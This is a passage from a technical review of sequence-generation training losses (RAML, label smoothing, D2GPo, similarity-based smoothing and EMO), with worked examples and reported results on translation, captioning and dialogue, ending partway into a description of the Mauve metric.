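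The objection about noise is stronger than the reviewer made it. Under Hamming distance, each word changes independently with probability $c$, and a changed word is equally likely to become any of the other $V-1$ words in the vocabulary. So at every position, the target probability is $1 - c$ for the reference word and $c/(V-1)$ for each other word. This is the label-smoothing target with $\epsilon = cV/(V-1)$. "Happy" and "galaxy" get the same probability when both are wrong, so a sentence's target probability depends on how many words are wrong but not on which words replaced them.

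RAML differs from label smoothing here only in the text that precedes each predicted word, which comes from an altered reference instead of the original. Dai, Xie and Hovy (2018), in *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization*, count this as a benefit, because training on imperfect preceding text reduces exposure bias. Koyamada, Kikuchi and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Sequence Model Training via α-divergence Minimization*, consider exposure bias unsolved, because the model still doesn't train on its own outputs. The benefit is probably partial, since random errors don't closely resemble the errors a trained model makes.

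Most of the altered sentences are also bad English. If ten words in a vocabulary of 10,000 could replace "glad", a random substitution would pick one about once in a thousand times. The rest of the time it would produce something like "I am galaxy to see you here today", and the model would train on that as if it were a reference. Elbayad and colleagues later drew replacements from smaller, more relevant word sets. Edit distance also ignores meaning. "I am not glad to see you here today" is one insertion away from the reference, while many good paraphrases are five or six edits away.

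In *Connecting the Dots Between MLE and RL for Sequence Prediction*, Tan, Hu and colleagues (2018) describe maximum likelihood, RAML and plain data noise in one framework, where the methods differ in their rewards and in two weights. Maximum likelihood corresponds to a reward of 1 for an exact copy of the reference and minus infinity for anything else. Random noise relaxes this reward slightly around each reference. They judge its effect to be essentially the same as RAML's, except that a task score guides RAML. That guidance adds very little when the score is Hamming distance, so a fair test of the idea needs a score that distinguishes good substitutions from bad ones.

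### What the model converges to

Two training pairs may have the same input but different references, for example when several people caption one picture, and RAML then has two targets for that input. In *Softmax Q-Distribution Estimation for Structured Prediction*, Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017) pointed out that nobody had shown what a model learns from such targets, or proved that its outputs should score better than those of a model trained by likelihood.

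With enough data, the model learns the average of the targets, weighted by how often each reference occurs:

$$Q'(z \mid x) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, \frac{e^{r(z,y)/\tau}}{\sum_{z'} e^{r(z',y)/\tau}}$$

This is the blurred distribution of the previous section, with the task score as the kernel. Ma and colleagues compare it with the best possible strategy for earning rewards, the Bayes decision rule, which picks the output with the highest expected reward over all the references that people might give. They define the softmax Q-distribution, which ranks outputs by that expected reward:

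$$Q(z \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau} \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, r(z,y)\right)$$

The most probable output under $Q$ is the Bayes choice at any temperature. RAML's $Q'$ differs from $Q$ only in averaging after the exponential rather than before it, so RAML approximates $Q$.

The approximation can still rank the wrong output first. Suppose people describe a picture with caption A half the time and caption B half the time, and that A and B share no words and score 0 against each other. A third caption, which nobody wrote, scores 0.6 against both. Its expected reward is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for A and B, so it is the Bayes choice. Maximum likelihood training gives it no probability. At a temperature of 0.5, RAML gives it 0.28 and the other two 0.36 each. RAML ranks it first only at temperatures above about 1.2, where the target distribution is almost uniform. At a temperature of 2, for example,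 the third caption has 0.338 and the others have 0.331 each.

The main theorem reflects this trade-off. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, Q') \le \frac{2R}{\tau}$$

so the approximation improves as the temperature rises. As Ma and colleagues note, $Q$ itself becomes uniform in that limit and says less and less about which output to prefer. At useful temperatures the guarantee is weak. For BLEU, with $R = 1$, a temperature of 0.4 gives a bound of 5, which would allow $Q'$ to understate probabilities by a factor of about 150 on (geometric) average. A second theorem covers temperatures near 0 and gives a small error when the plausible references cluster tightly around one output. That is an easy case, in which likelihood would often pick the same output.

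Ma and colleagues also trained models on $Q$ directly, by averaging the rewards over all the references for an input before taking the exponential. When each input has a single reference, as in most translation data, this method is identical to RAML. On artificial data with four classes and ten labels per input, the direct method achieved higher reward than RAML, and the gap narrowed as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 3, as the theorem predicts.

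The distinction made little difference on real captions. On 123,000 pictures with at least five captions each, maximum likelihood training scored 26.91 BLEU, RAML 27.62 and the direct method 27.54, with the last two each at their best temperature. Captions for the same picture had an average pairwise BLEU of only about 10, so a consensus caption was hard to find.

RAML did improve on likelihood in three tasks with one reference per input: finding names in text, parsing (working out which word in a sentence depends on which) and German–English translation. The reward in these tasks was a real task score, namely the share of correct labels for names, the share of correct links for parsing and sentence-level BLEU for translation.

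| Task | Measure | Likelihood | RAML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | F1 (combines precision and recall) | 84.9 | 86.0 |
| Names | Exact match (%) | 78.8 | 80.1 |
| Parsing | Correct links (%) | 90.7 | 91.1 |
| Parsing | Exact match (%) | 39.9 | 39.4 |
| Translation | BLEU | 27.66 | 28.77 |
| Translation | Exact match (%) | 3.79 | 3.35 |

In parsing and translation, RAML got better task scores, while maximum likelihood training reproduced the reference exactly more often. Each method did better on the measure it trains for, which is good evidence for the theory. The results again depended on temperature, and for names RAML did better than maximum likelihood at a temperature of 0.2 but worse from 0.3 upwards.

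The translation gain of 1.1 BLEU is also the best sign that a more informative score helps. Koyamada and colleagues ran RAML with Hamming distance on the same German–English data and found almost no gain over maximum likelihood. With beam search, which keeps several partial translations at each step, RAML scored 28.35 BLEU and maximum likelihood scored 28.26. When the program took the most likely word each time, RAML scored lower, at 27.50 against 27.96. However, the two groups used different systems and sampling methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the score.

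### Other ways to train on a score

RAML gives a whole sentence one reward, which doesn't separate the contributions of individual words. Dai and colleagues derived the token-by-token target that reproduces RAML's target over sentences. The value of adding a word is the immediate change in the score plus a softened maximum over everything that could follow. A second network learns these values with access to the reference, which makes its task much easier than the translator's. The translator then trains on the resulting soft targets. Dai and colleagues report that this outperformed RAML on two benchmarks, though samples from the learned target weren't varied enough, so they had to use RAML's sampling scheme instead.

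Another line of work looks for a point between RAML and reinforcement learning. Koyamada and colleagues used the alpha-divergence, a family of measures that contains both directions of the KL divergence:

$$D^{(\alpha)}(p \,\|\, q) = \frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\left(1 - \sum_y p(y)^\alpha q(y)^{1-\alpha}\right)$$

Its gradient is a likelihood gradient in which each output has a weight proportional to $p^\alpha q^{1-\alpha}$. As $\alpha$ approaches 0 this becomes RAML, and as it approaches 1 it becomes reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. In between, an output gets the most weight if it has both a high task score and a high probability under the model, which should filter out much of the nonsense that random substitution creates. The gains were small, with the best setting, $\alpha = 0.5$, scoring 28.49 BLEU with beam search, 0.14 above RAML and 0.23 above likelihood. Tan and colleagues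 instead moved gradually during training from likelihood towards methods that explore more widely, and reported better results than earlier methods on translation and summarisation.

Expected-risk training drops the fixed target altogether. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, proposed it for neural translators as a way to optimise the evaluation score directly. In the form that Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2017), in *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, tested, the model generates a set $U$ of candidate outputs, and the loss is their average cost, weighted by the model's own probabilities:

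$$L_{\text{risk}} = \sum_{u \in U} \text{cost}(u)\, \frac{p(u)}{\sum_{u' \in U} p(u')}$$

If the penalty for an output is one minus its BLEU score, the two models in the three-sentence example have risks of 0.43 and 0.84. Margin losses instead use these penalties to set how far the model must score the best candidate above a worse one. The required gap grows with the difference in penalty, so a serious error must score further below the best candidate than a slight one.

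Edunov and colleagues compared these losses on German–English translation, each combined with label smoothing and averaged over five runs. Plain likelihood scored 31.78 BLEU, label smoothing alone 32.23, the three margin losses between 32.55 and 32.71, and expected risk 32.84. Label smoothing, which does not grade outputs, accounts for 0.45 of the 1.06 points between likelihood and expected risk. The remaining 0.61 is well outside the variation between runs, but training on the model's own outputs may contribute as much to it as the grading does.

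Generating fresh candidates at every training step scored 0.4 BLEU higher than using a set prepared in advance, but training with the prepared set processed 26 times as much data in the same time. Every run started from a model trained token by token. On English–French translation, with 35.5 million sentence pairs, training with expected risk added 0.37 BLEU to one strong model and 0.2 to a stronger one.

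Training a model to raise one score can make its output worse in ways that score doesn't measure. When Edunov and colleagues trained a summariser to do well on ROUGE-1, which counts single words shared with a reference summary, its ROUGE-1 score rose from 36.53 to 36.96. Its score on ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, fell from 18.10 to 17.61.

In *Minimum Divergence vs. Maximum Margin*, Zhang and Zhao (2019) divided methods for training with evaluation scores into minimum-divergence and maximum-margin groups and compared them on translation and summarisation. RAML and the alpha-divergence losses fit in the minimum-divergence group. Zhang and Zhao also derived a new criterion from their analysis, which usually did better than the existing methods. This result and the small differences that Edunov and colleagues found between losses suggest that the exact form of the loss matters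 less than having a useful score.

### Whole-sentence grading in large language models

Jurafsky and Martin describe how developers of large language models use likelihood in the early stages of training and grade whole outputs at the end, based on people's choices between responses. Reinforcement learning is a standard method for that last stage. The reward often comes from a second model that predicts which response people would prefer, so it can account for meaning, which edit distance can't. The language model already writes fluent text by then, so it produces enough good samples to learn from. This removes much of the difficulty that RAML was designed to avoid.

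## The view that words of similar meaning should share the target

If the reference is "I am glad", edit distance gives "I am galaxy" as much credit as "I am happy". Besides extending RAML, Elbayad and colleagues tried grading each word separately, using word vectors to decide how much credit a replacement deserves. "Happy" then gets a sizeable share of the target, while "galaxy" gets almost none. D2GPo, which ranks words by their closeness to the reference word, and a similarity-based form of label smoothing for dialogue later used the same idea. All three methods assume that a word close to the reference word could have replaced it.

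### A target built from word vectors

Programs learn embeddings, or word vectors, from text and give similar vectors to words that occur in similar surroundings. Elbayad and colleagues used GloVe, a common method of computing them, and measured the similarity $s(v, y^*)$ between a word $v$ and the reference word $y^*$ by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The target is a softmax of these similarities:

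$$r(v \mid y^*) = \frac{e^{s(v,\,y^*)/\tau}}{\sum_{v'} e^{s(v',\,y^*)/\tau}}$$

This is RAML's formula with words in place of sentences. Suppose "glad", "happy", "angry" and "galaxy" have similarities of 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 to "glad". At a temperature of 0.1, their target probabilities are about 0.72, 0.27, 0.01 and 0. The loss is then 0.88 for model A, which favours "happy", and 1.50 for model B, which favours "galaxy". Maximum likelihood gives both models a loss of 0.916.

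A program can compute this target exactly, without drawing altered sentences. Smoothing every word separately also gives some credit to an enormous number of sentences. However, it relies on what Elbayad and colleagues call a naive assumption that the words are independent. If the reference is "an apple", the target at the second position gives credit to "pear", even though the preceding word is "an".

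With a large vocabulary, unrelated words can together take much of the target probability if the temperature is too high, which the four-word example does not show. The captioning experiment had a vocabulary of 9,800 words. If all the words other than "glad", "happy" and "angry" had a similarity of 0.1, each would get a tiny probability at a temperature of 0.1, but together they would get 0.47, leaving 0.39 for "glad" and 0.14 for "happy". At a temperature of 0.05, "glad" would get 0.88, "happy" 0.12 and the unrelated words almost nothing.

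A single temperature therefore controls both how much the reference keeps and how the other words divide the rest. Elbayad and colleagues added a second setting, $\alpha$, which mixes the smoothed loss with the ordinary one:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{token}} + (1 - \alpha) L_{\text{likelihood}}$$

This is the same as training on a weighted average of the soft target and the one-hot target. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the four words would have targets of 0.86, 0.13, 0.01 and 0. Both settings were chosen on validation data.

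### Helping rare words

Rare words tend to have other rare words as their nearest neighbours, so smoothing by similarity alone moves little probability between rare and common words. Elbayad and colleagues changed the similarity to encourage such exchanges:

$$s'(v, y^*) = s(v, y^*) - \beta \min\left(\frac{f(v)}{f(y^*)}, \frac{f(y^*)}{f(v)}\right)$$

Here $f$ is a word's frequency and $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. The penalty is largest for two words of equal frequency. An earlier version simply penalised common words, which helps rare alternatives when the reference is common. They found that rare references also benefited from sharing their target with common words, so they made the penalty symmetrical.

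Suppose "happy" is ten times as common as "glad", the other two words are as common as "glad", and $\beta$ is 0.1. The similarity of "happy" falls only from 0.9 to 0.89. Taken literally, the formula also lowers the similarity of "glad" to itself from 1 to 0.9, because a word has the same frequency as itself. At a temperature of 0.1, the target becomes 0.52 for "glad" and 0.47 for "happy". A correction this strong would leave the reference word only slightly ahead of "happy", so mixing in the one-hot target matters even more.

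### Results for captions

The captioning experiment used about 82,000 training pictures and 5,000 test pictures from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs with five human captions each. One network received a single summary of the picture, while a stronger one used attention to focus on different parts of the picture for each word. The main measure was CIDEr, which scores a caption by its similarity to the human captions.

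Besides token smoothing, Elbayad and colleagues tested several versions of sentence smoothing, their name for RAML and its variants. Replacement words came from the whole vocabulary, the captions in the same training batch of ten pictures, or the five captions of the same picture. The reward was either Hamming distance or CIDEr. They estimated the CIDEr version by importance sampling, which Norouzi and colleagues had left for future work. A "lazy" version saved time by predicting each word of an altered caption from the original caption's preceding words.

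| Training | CIDEr without attention | CIDEr with attention |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 93.59 | 101.63 |
| Likelihood with an entropy bonus | 93.61 | 99.77 |
| Token smoothing | 95.79 | 102.33 |
| Token smoothing with rare-word correction | 97.47 | 102.81 |
| Sentence smoothing, Hamming, whole vocabulary | 96.37 | 101.25 |
| Sentence smoothing, CIDEr, words from the picture's captions | 96.81 | 102.23 |
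| Lazy, Hamming, whole vocabulary | 94.26 | 101.58 |
| Lazy, Hamming, words from the batch | 96.65 | 102.03 |
| Token and sentence smoothing, CIDEr, words from the picture's captions | 99.92 | 103.81 |

Token smoothing with the rare-word correction improved the weaker network by 3.88 points and the stronger one by 1.18. The entropy bonus, which rewards a model for spreading its probability without regard to meaning, had no effect on the weaker network and made the stronger one worse. So lower confidence alone doesn't explain the gain from token smoothing.

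Random replacement under Hamming distance differs from label smoothing only in the preceding text. The lazy version removes that difference, so when it samples from the whole vocabulary, it is label smoothing apart from sampling noise. It scored 94.26 and 101.58, while token smoothing without the rare-word correction scored 95.79 and 102.33. Grading by similarity therefore worked better than spreading the probability evenly.

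However, drawing the replacements from the current batch did about as well as similarity, at 96.65 and 102.03. These replacements are common caption words with no special relation to the reference word. Elbayad and colleagues note that drawing them this way roughly imitates the word frequencies of the training set. Much of the benefit of similarity may therefore come from keeping words like "galaxy" out of the target, which a list of common caption words does nearly as well.

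The best of the six combinations compared, token smoothing with sentence smoothing, raised CIDEr by 6.33 points for the network without attention and 2.18 points for the network with it. With attention, three of the other five combinations scored below plain likelihood, so the benefit depended heavily on the reward and the replacement words.

The captions show near misses as well as improvements. For a picture of a man looking at a hot dog, the likelihood model described him as holding a donut, the token-smoothed model a sandwich, and the combined model a hot dog. But for a picture of a person skateboarding on a wooden walkway, the likelihood model mentioned the skateboard, while the token-smoothed model described the person as standing on a bench.

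Token smoothing also adds little training time. It raised the time for a training step from 347 to 359 milliseconds, compared with 390 for ordinary sentence smoothing from the whole vocabulary. But its results were well short of the best captioning systems of the time. On the public MS-COCO test server, five combined models scored 103.9, while three systems that followed likelihood training with reinforcement learning on CIDEr scored between 114.7 and 117.9. Some of those systems used better information about the pictures, so the training method accounts for only part of the gap.

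### Results for translation

For translation, Elbayad and colleagues used 12 million English–French sentence pairs from WMT'14 and about 150,000 German–English pairs from IWSLT'14, a collection of translated talks. The table gives BLEU scores.

| Training | English–French | German–English |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 30.03 | 27.55 |
| Token smoothing | 30.16 | 27.69 |
| Token smoothing with rare-word correction | 30.19 | 27.83 |
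| Sentence smoothing, Hamming, whole vocabulary | 30.85 | 27.98 |
| Sentence smoothing, Hamming, words from the batch | 31.18 | 28.54 |
| Sentence smoothing, BLEU, words from the batch | 31.29 | 28.56 |
| Token and sentence smoothing, BLEU, words from the batch | 31.39 | 28.74 |

Sentence smoothing accounted for 1.26 of the 1.36 points gained on English–French and 1.01 of the 1.19 points gained on German–English. Adding similar words to the target contributed only 0.10 and 0.18 points.

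Even within sentence smoothing, the task score contributed little to the gain. Taking replacement words from the current batch instead of the whole vocabulary added 0.33 and 0.56 points, while replacing Hamming distance with BLEU added 0.11 and 0.02. Sensible replacement words and imperfect preceding text seem to have mattered more than grading the errors exactly.

Token smoothing may suit captioning better than translation because a picture leaves more choice of words than a source sentence does. The gain also depends on the strength of the model. With the rare-word correction, token smoothing raised the BLEU score of captions from 30.14 to 31.76 without attention, but only from 33.11 to 33.25 with it. The smaller gain is about the size of those in translation, where the model also had attention.

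### D2GPo: a prior over ranked tokens

Li and colleagues proposed the data-dependent Gaussian prior objective (D2GPo) to remedy negative diversity ignorance. D2GPo orders the tokens in the vocabulary by their closeness to the reference and assigns them probabilities along a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve, so tokens further from the reference get less probability. In machine learning, a Gaussian prior usually means the assumption that a network's weights are small, whatever the training data. Trainers impose that assumption through a penalty on large weights called L2 regularisation.

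Suppose the order around "glad" is "glad", "happy", "angry", "galaxy", and the curve has a standard deviation of one place. A token $k$ places from the reference has a weight of $e^{-k^2/2}$. Dividing each weight by the total gives a prior of 0.57 for "glad", 0.35 for "happy", 0.08 for "angry" and 0.01 for "galaxy".

D2GPo keeps the likelihood loss and adds a KL divergence that compares this prior, $g$, with the model's prediction. If the divergence runs from the prior to the prediction, as it runs from target to prediction in likelihood training, and $\lambda$ is its weight, the loss is

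$$L = -\log p_{\text{ref}} + \lambda D_{\text{KL}}(g \,\|\, p)$$

Up to a constant and an overall scale, this equals the cross-entropy for a single soft target that mixes the one-hot target, with weight $1/(1+\lambda)$, and the prior, with weight $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the four words would have targets of about 0.961, 0.031, 0.007 and 0.001. In this form, D2GPo differs from token smoothing only in how it divides the probability among the wrong tokens.

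Assigning probability by similarity rank alone discards information about distance. Every token has a nearest neighbour, even a surname or a chemical term that nothing could replace. If the width of the curve is fixed, that neighbour gets as much probability as "happy" gets when the target is "glad". A softmax of similarities gives the neighbour less when it is further away. However, ranks are less sensitive to the scale of the similarities, which differs between sets of word vectors.

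Li and colleagues tested D2GPo on supervised translation (which learns from pairs of sentences), unsupervised translation (which learns without such pairs), summarisation, storytelling and image captioning. They report better performance on all five tasks.

Much the same group then used D2GPo in an entry to the WMT 2020 translation competition. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *SJTU-NICT's Supervised and Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Systems*, give scores before and after adding it:

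| Translation | BLEU without D2GPo | BLEU with D2GPo |
|---|---|---|
| Polish to English | 30.0 | 30.9 |
| English to Chinese | 37.2 | 37.7 |
| German to Upper Sorbian | 54.5 | 54.6 |
| Upper Sorbian to German | 53.9 | 54.5 |

Upper Sorbian is a minority language of eastern Germany with little translated text. The group added D2GPo last for the two Sorbian directions, after several other improvements to the same system, so there may have been less left to gain. The gains for these directions were 0.2 and 1.0 points on the competition's official test set.

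D2GPo helped in all four directions, but connecting the translator to a pretrained language model helped more, by 1.4 points for Polish and 1.7 for Chinese. The entry came first in three directions, but it combined several models and methods, so its ranking is not evidence for D2GPo in particular. None of these comparisons tests D2GPo against label smoothing, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the order and how much from a softer target.

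### An outside test in dialogue

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Diversifying Dialog Generation via Adaptive Label Smoothing*, did include both. They wanted chatbots to give fewer bland answers such as "I don't know", and compared their training method, AdaLabel, with nine existing ones. Their two data sets were DailyDialog, which contains everyday conversations, and OpenSubtitles, which contains film dialogue. They also counted how often each model used rare words, those that occur fewer than 100 times in the data.

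| Training | DailyDialog: BLEU | DailyDialog: rare words (%) | OpenSubtitles: BLEU | OpenSubtitles: rare words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 2.61 | 2.99 | 2.57 | 0.84 |
| Label smoothing | 2.86 | 2.44 | 3.84 | 0.51 |
| D2GPo | 2.93 | 2.20 | 3.35 | 0.19 |
| Human replies | not applicable | 13.7 | not applicable | 4.75 |

D2GPo scored higher than maximum likelihood on BLEU, but it was only slightly ahead of label smoothing on one data set and clearly behind it on the other. It also used the fewest rare words of all the methods on both data sets. Label smoothing also reduced the use of rare words, so the order of the tokens isn't the only cause. The same pattern appeared when the models sampled from their ten most likely tokens instead of always taking the most likely one. Elbayad and colleagues designed their correction to promote rare words, and D2GPo has no equivalent correction.

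D2GPo did better with human judges, who compared AdaLabel's replies with those of each other method on 200 prompts from each data set. On DailyDialog, AdaLabel's share of wins minus its share of losses in overall preference was 17 percentage points against likelihood, 2.7 against label smoothing and 0.8 against D2GPo. D2GPo came closest to AdaLabel on both data sets, though the judges found its replies less fluent than AdaLabel's on film dialogue. Every comparison was with AdaLabel, so the results don't directly show that people prefer D2GPo to label smoothing.

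The test may also have put D2GPo at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues tuned label smoothing on validation data but used the settings that D2GPo's inventors recommended, which may not suit dialogue.

### Similarity-based label smoothing

Saha, Das and Srihari (2021), in *Similarity Based Label Smoothing For Dialogue Generation*, kept the basic form of label smoothing. The reference word gets a fixed share of the target, $1 - \epsilon$, and the other words share $\epsilon$ in proportion to their similarity to it, except that words at or below a similarity threshold get nothing. In their example, the reply is "I am doing good". Replacing "good" with "great" or "awesome" would mean much the same, "bad" would be logical but change the message, and "aeroplane" would make no sense.

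For "glad", with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a threshold of 0.5, "happy" would get 0.06, "angry" 0.04 and "galaxy" nothing. "Angry" gets two-thirds as much as "happy", whereas with the softmax at a temperature of 0.1 it got only a twentieth as much. Dividing in direct proportion therefore does a poor job of separating synonyms from words that are merely related.

The threshold matters more in a large vocabulary. Without it, 9,800 words with similarities around 0.1 would receive almost all of $\epsilon$. "Happy" would get about 0.0001, and the result would be close to ordinary label smoothing. If the threshold is too high, hardly any words pass it and the effect of smoothing disappears.

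Saha and colleagues trained small transformers on DailyDialog and on EmpatheticDialogues, a set of 25,000 conversations about emotional situations. They tried 30 combinations of settings on each. The best similarity-based setting scored 2.19 BLEU on DailyDialog, compared with 1.95 for the best baseline, an improvement of 12.7 percent. On EmpatheticDialogues the improvement was 1.4 percent, from 2.41 to 2.44. (The scores are so low because a good reply may share hardly any wording with the reference.)

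The first of these gains is weak evidence that similarity helps. Saha and colleagues ran every setting with both cross-entropy and KL divergence. For a fixed target, these losses differ only by a constant, the target's entropy, and for a one-hot target they are identical. Yet on DailyDialog, training without smoothing scored 1.66 with one and 1.95 with the other. This difference must come from chance or from details of the code, and it is larger than the 0.25 points gained from similarity. Saha and colleagues suggest that the entropy term makes the gradients smaller, but subtracting a constant can't change the gradients.

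The two losses are equivalent, so averaging over them gives a steadier comparison. The next table does this and, where smoothing applies, also averages over the two smoothing strengths, 0.1 and 0.2.

| Target | DailyDialog: average BLEU | EmpatheticDialogues: average BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 1.80 | 2.28 |
| Label smoothing | 1.78 | 2.26 |
| Similarity, thresholds of 0 and 0.5 | 1.97 | 2.34 |
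| Similarity, threshold of 0.8 | 1.65 | 2.31 |
| Similarity, thresholds of 0 and 0.5, synonyms only | 1.84 | 2.25 |

On average, similarity with the lower thresholds still scored 0.19 and 0.08 points higher than smoothing evenly. That is some evidence for grading by similarity, but differences this small could easily change with other data.

Words with different meanings can have similar vectors, so Saha and colleagues removed every word that WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning, doesn't list as a synonym of the reference. The last row of the table gives the results of this change, which lowered the average scores. For "fun", the only synonym in the model's vocabulary was "play", which therefore got the entire 0.1. "Play" is also a poor replacement in a sentence like "the party was fun", so a synonym list needs to fit the context as well as the word.

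### Similar words that can't replace each other

Synonyms usually have similar vectors, but so do many words that a writer could never exchange.

| Kind of word | Reference | A similar word | Effect of the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | "The bridge is safe" | "dangerous" | The opposite claim |
| Weekdays | "We close on Tuesday" | "Wednesday" | The wrong day |
| Numbers | "Take two tablets" | "three" | The wrong dose |
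| Names | "The train to Paris" | "London" | The wrong city |
| Word fragments | "gal" in "gal" + "axy" | "girl" | "girlaxy", which isn't a word |

The earlier example gave "angry" a conveniently low similarity of 0.6. People write "I am angry" in many of the same places as "I am glad", so the similarity could be higher. At 0.85, the softmax with a temperature of 0.1 would give "angry" 0.14 of the target and "happy" 0.23. A small change in the vectors can therefore turn a mistake with almost no share of the target into one of the main alternatives.

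Label smoothing also gives probability to wrong days and numbers, but it spreads that probability over thousands of tokens, so each gets very little. Smoothing by similarity concentrates the same total probability on a few plausible errors, often the ones readers are least likely to notice. A reader will spot "we close on galaxy" immediately but can't tell from the sentence that "Wednesday" should be "Tuesday".

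The effect on the output depends on how the model chooses words. Suppose the source sentence specifies the day, and the target gives "Tuesday" a probability of 0.88 and each of the other six days 0.02. A model that learns this target perfectly still writes "Tuesday" if it always takes the most likely token. If it samples, it gets about one day in eight wrong, and a text with five such days has all of them right only about 53 percent of the time. More data wouldn't remove this error, whereas maximum likelihood training would move the probability of the correct day towards 1.

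Translation scores are a poor check on this danger. BLEU counts only shared wording, so a method could raise the average score while introducing a few serious factual errors.

Sharing the target is also difficult when the vocabulary includes word fragments, as it did in the WMT entry and in the tests by Wang and colleagues, whose vocabulary had 30,522 whole words and fragments. A fragment such as "gal" can belong to "galaxy", "gallery" and "gallon", so no single neighbour of it is right in all three. Synonyms may also be split into different numbers of fragments, and a method that exchanges one token for another can't then replace one synonym with the other.

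Elbayad and colleagues got better results with GloVe vectors trained on the MS-COCO captions themselves than with public vectors trained on far more text from Wikipedia and news. This is probably because captions use words in a narrow range of senses, so words that appear in similar contexts there are more often acceptable substitutes.

Even when the vectors are trained on the right kind of text, each pair of words has the same similarity in every sentence. "Great" can replace "good" in "I am doing good" but not in "she left for good". Saha and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores context and propose using vectors that change with the sentence.

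## The view that each wrong word should cost its distance from the right one

Token smoothing and D2GPo put similar words into the target and then apply the usual logarithmic loss. EMO, which Ren and colleagues proposed, keeps the one-hot target and puts similarity into the loss. Each wrong token adds its probability multiplied by its distance from the reference, so probability on "galaxy" increases the loss more than the same amount on "happy". EMO is named after the earth mover's distance, often called the Wasserstein distance, which comes from the study of how to transport goods cheaply.

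### Moving probability at the lowest cost

Suppose the target gives "glad" 0.6 and "happy" 0.4, while a model gives them 0.4 and 0.6. Moving 0.2 of the probability from "happy" to "glad" turns the model's distribution into the target. If moving a full unit between these words costs 0.1, the distance is 0.02. In general, the earth mover's distance is the total cost of the cheapest plan:

$$\text{EMD}(p, q) = \min_{\gamma} \sum_{i,j} \gamma_{ij}\, C_{ij}$$

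Here $\gamma_{ij}$ is the amount of probability moved from token $i$ to token $j$, and $C_{ij}$ is the cost per unit moved. The amounts leaving token $i$ must add up to the model's probability $p_i$, and the amounts arriving at token $j$ must add up to the target's probability $q_j$.

Ren and colleagues set the cost to 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two tokens' vectors. They take these vectors from the output layer of a model already trained by likelihood and keep them fixed.

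Finding the optimal plan is impractical for a large vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, a plan consists of 2.5 billion amounts, and training would require a new plan for every position in the text. The running time of standard solvers grows as $|V|^3 \log |V|$ for a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens. An external solver also interrupts the chain of calculations that carries gradients back through the network.

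Ren and colleagues therefore use a simple plan, $\gamma_{ij} = p_i q_j$, which divides each token's probability in the proportions of the target. This plan is always valid but seldom the cheapest, so its cost is an upper bound:

$$\text{EMD}(p, q) \le \sum_{i,j} p_i\, q_j\, C_{ij}$$

For a one-hot target, only the terms that end at the reference remain. If $c_i$ is the cost of moving token $i$ to the reference, the bound becomes

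$$L = \sum_i p_i\, c_i$$

This is the average cost of a token drawn from the model. The bound is exact here because all the probability has to go to the reference, so only one plan is possible.

Subtracting the similarities in the earlier example (1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1) from 1 gives penalties of 0 for "glad", 0.1 for "happy", 0.4 for "angry" and 0.9 for "galaxy". Model A, which favours "happy", has a transport loss of 0.115, and model B, which favours "galaxy", has 0.475. Both models have a log loss of 0.916.

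### The push on each token

Raising the logit $z_i$ changes $p_i$ at the rate $p_i(1 - p_i)$ and every other $p_j$ at the rate $-p_i p_j$. Adding up the effects on the loss gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(c_i - L)$$

The optimiser therefore raises the logit of any token whose penalty is below the model's current average and lowers the rest. The table shows the gradients for model A, and its last column shows those for the combined loss that EMO uses in practice.

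| Token | Cost | Likelihood | Transport loss | EMO's combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| glad (reference) | 0 | −0.600 | −0.046 | −0.483 |
| happy | 0.1 | 0.500 | −0.008 | 0.220 |
| angry | 0.4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 0.082 |
| galaxy | 0.9 | 0.050 | 0.039 | 0.181 |

The transport loss slightly raises the logit of "happy", because its distance of 0.1 from "glad" is below the average distance of 0.115. Its probability still falls from 0.500 to 0.494 after one gradient step of size 1, because the logit of "glad" rises faster. Once the average distance drops below 0.1, the logit of "happy" falls too. On a single example, the transport loss therefore has the same minimum as likelihood, with all the probability on "glad", but it removes distant words first.

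The transport gradients are also small, and they nearly vanish for confident mistakes. If a model gave "glad" 0.001 and "galaxy" 0.999, likelihood would push "glad" up by 0.999 and the transport loss by only 0.0009. Ren and colleagues note that the transport loss may converge slowly when the model is weak, so they combine the two:

$$L_{\text{EMO}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(L_{\text{likelihood}} + w\,L\right), \qquad w = \frac{L_{\text{likelihood}}}{L}$$

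The weight $w$ gives both parts of the loss the same value, so it needs no tuning, and the optimiser treats it as a constant. For model A alone, $w$ is about 8. The combined loss again pushes "happy" down, though less than half as hard as likelihood does, and pushes "galaxy" down more than three times as hard. In practice, EMO increases the penalty on distant words more than it reduces the penalty on synonyms.

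### Measuring closeness to human text

Ren and colleagues judged their models mainly by Mauve, which measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles a collection of human ones. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced it in *MAUVE* (2021). Mauve uses a language model to turn each text into a vector and a clustering program to sort the vectors into groups, 500 by default. The share of human texts that falls in each group gives the distribution $q$, and the share of generated texts gives $p$.

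Comparing these directly by KL divergence could give infinity, since some groups may contain only one kind of text. Mauve instead compares each distribution with a mixture, $r = \lambda q + (1 - \lambda) p$. As $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1, the points

$$\left(e^{-c\,D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, r)},\; e^{-c\,D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, r)}\right)$$

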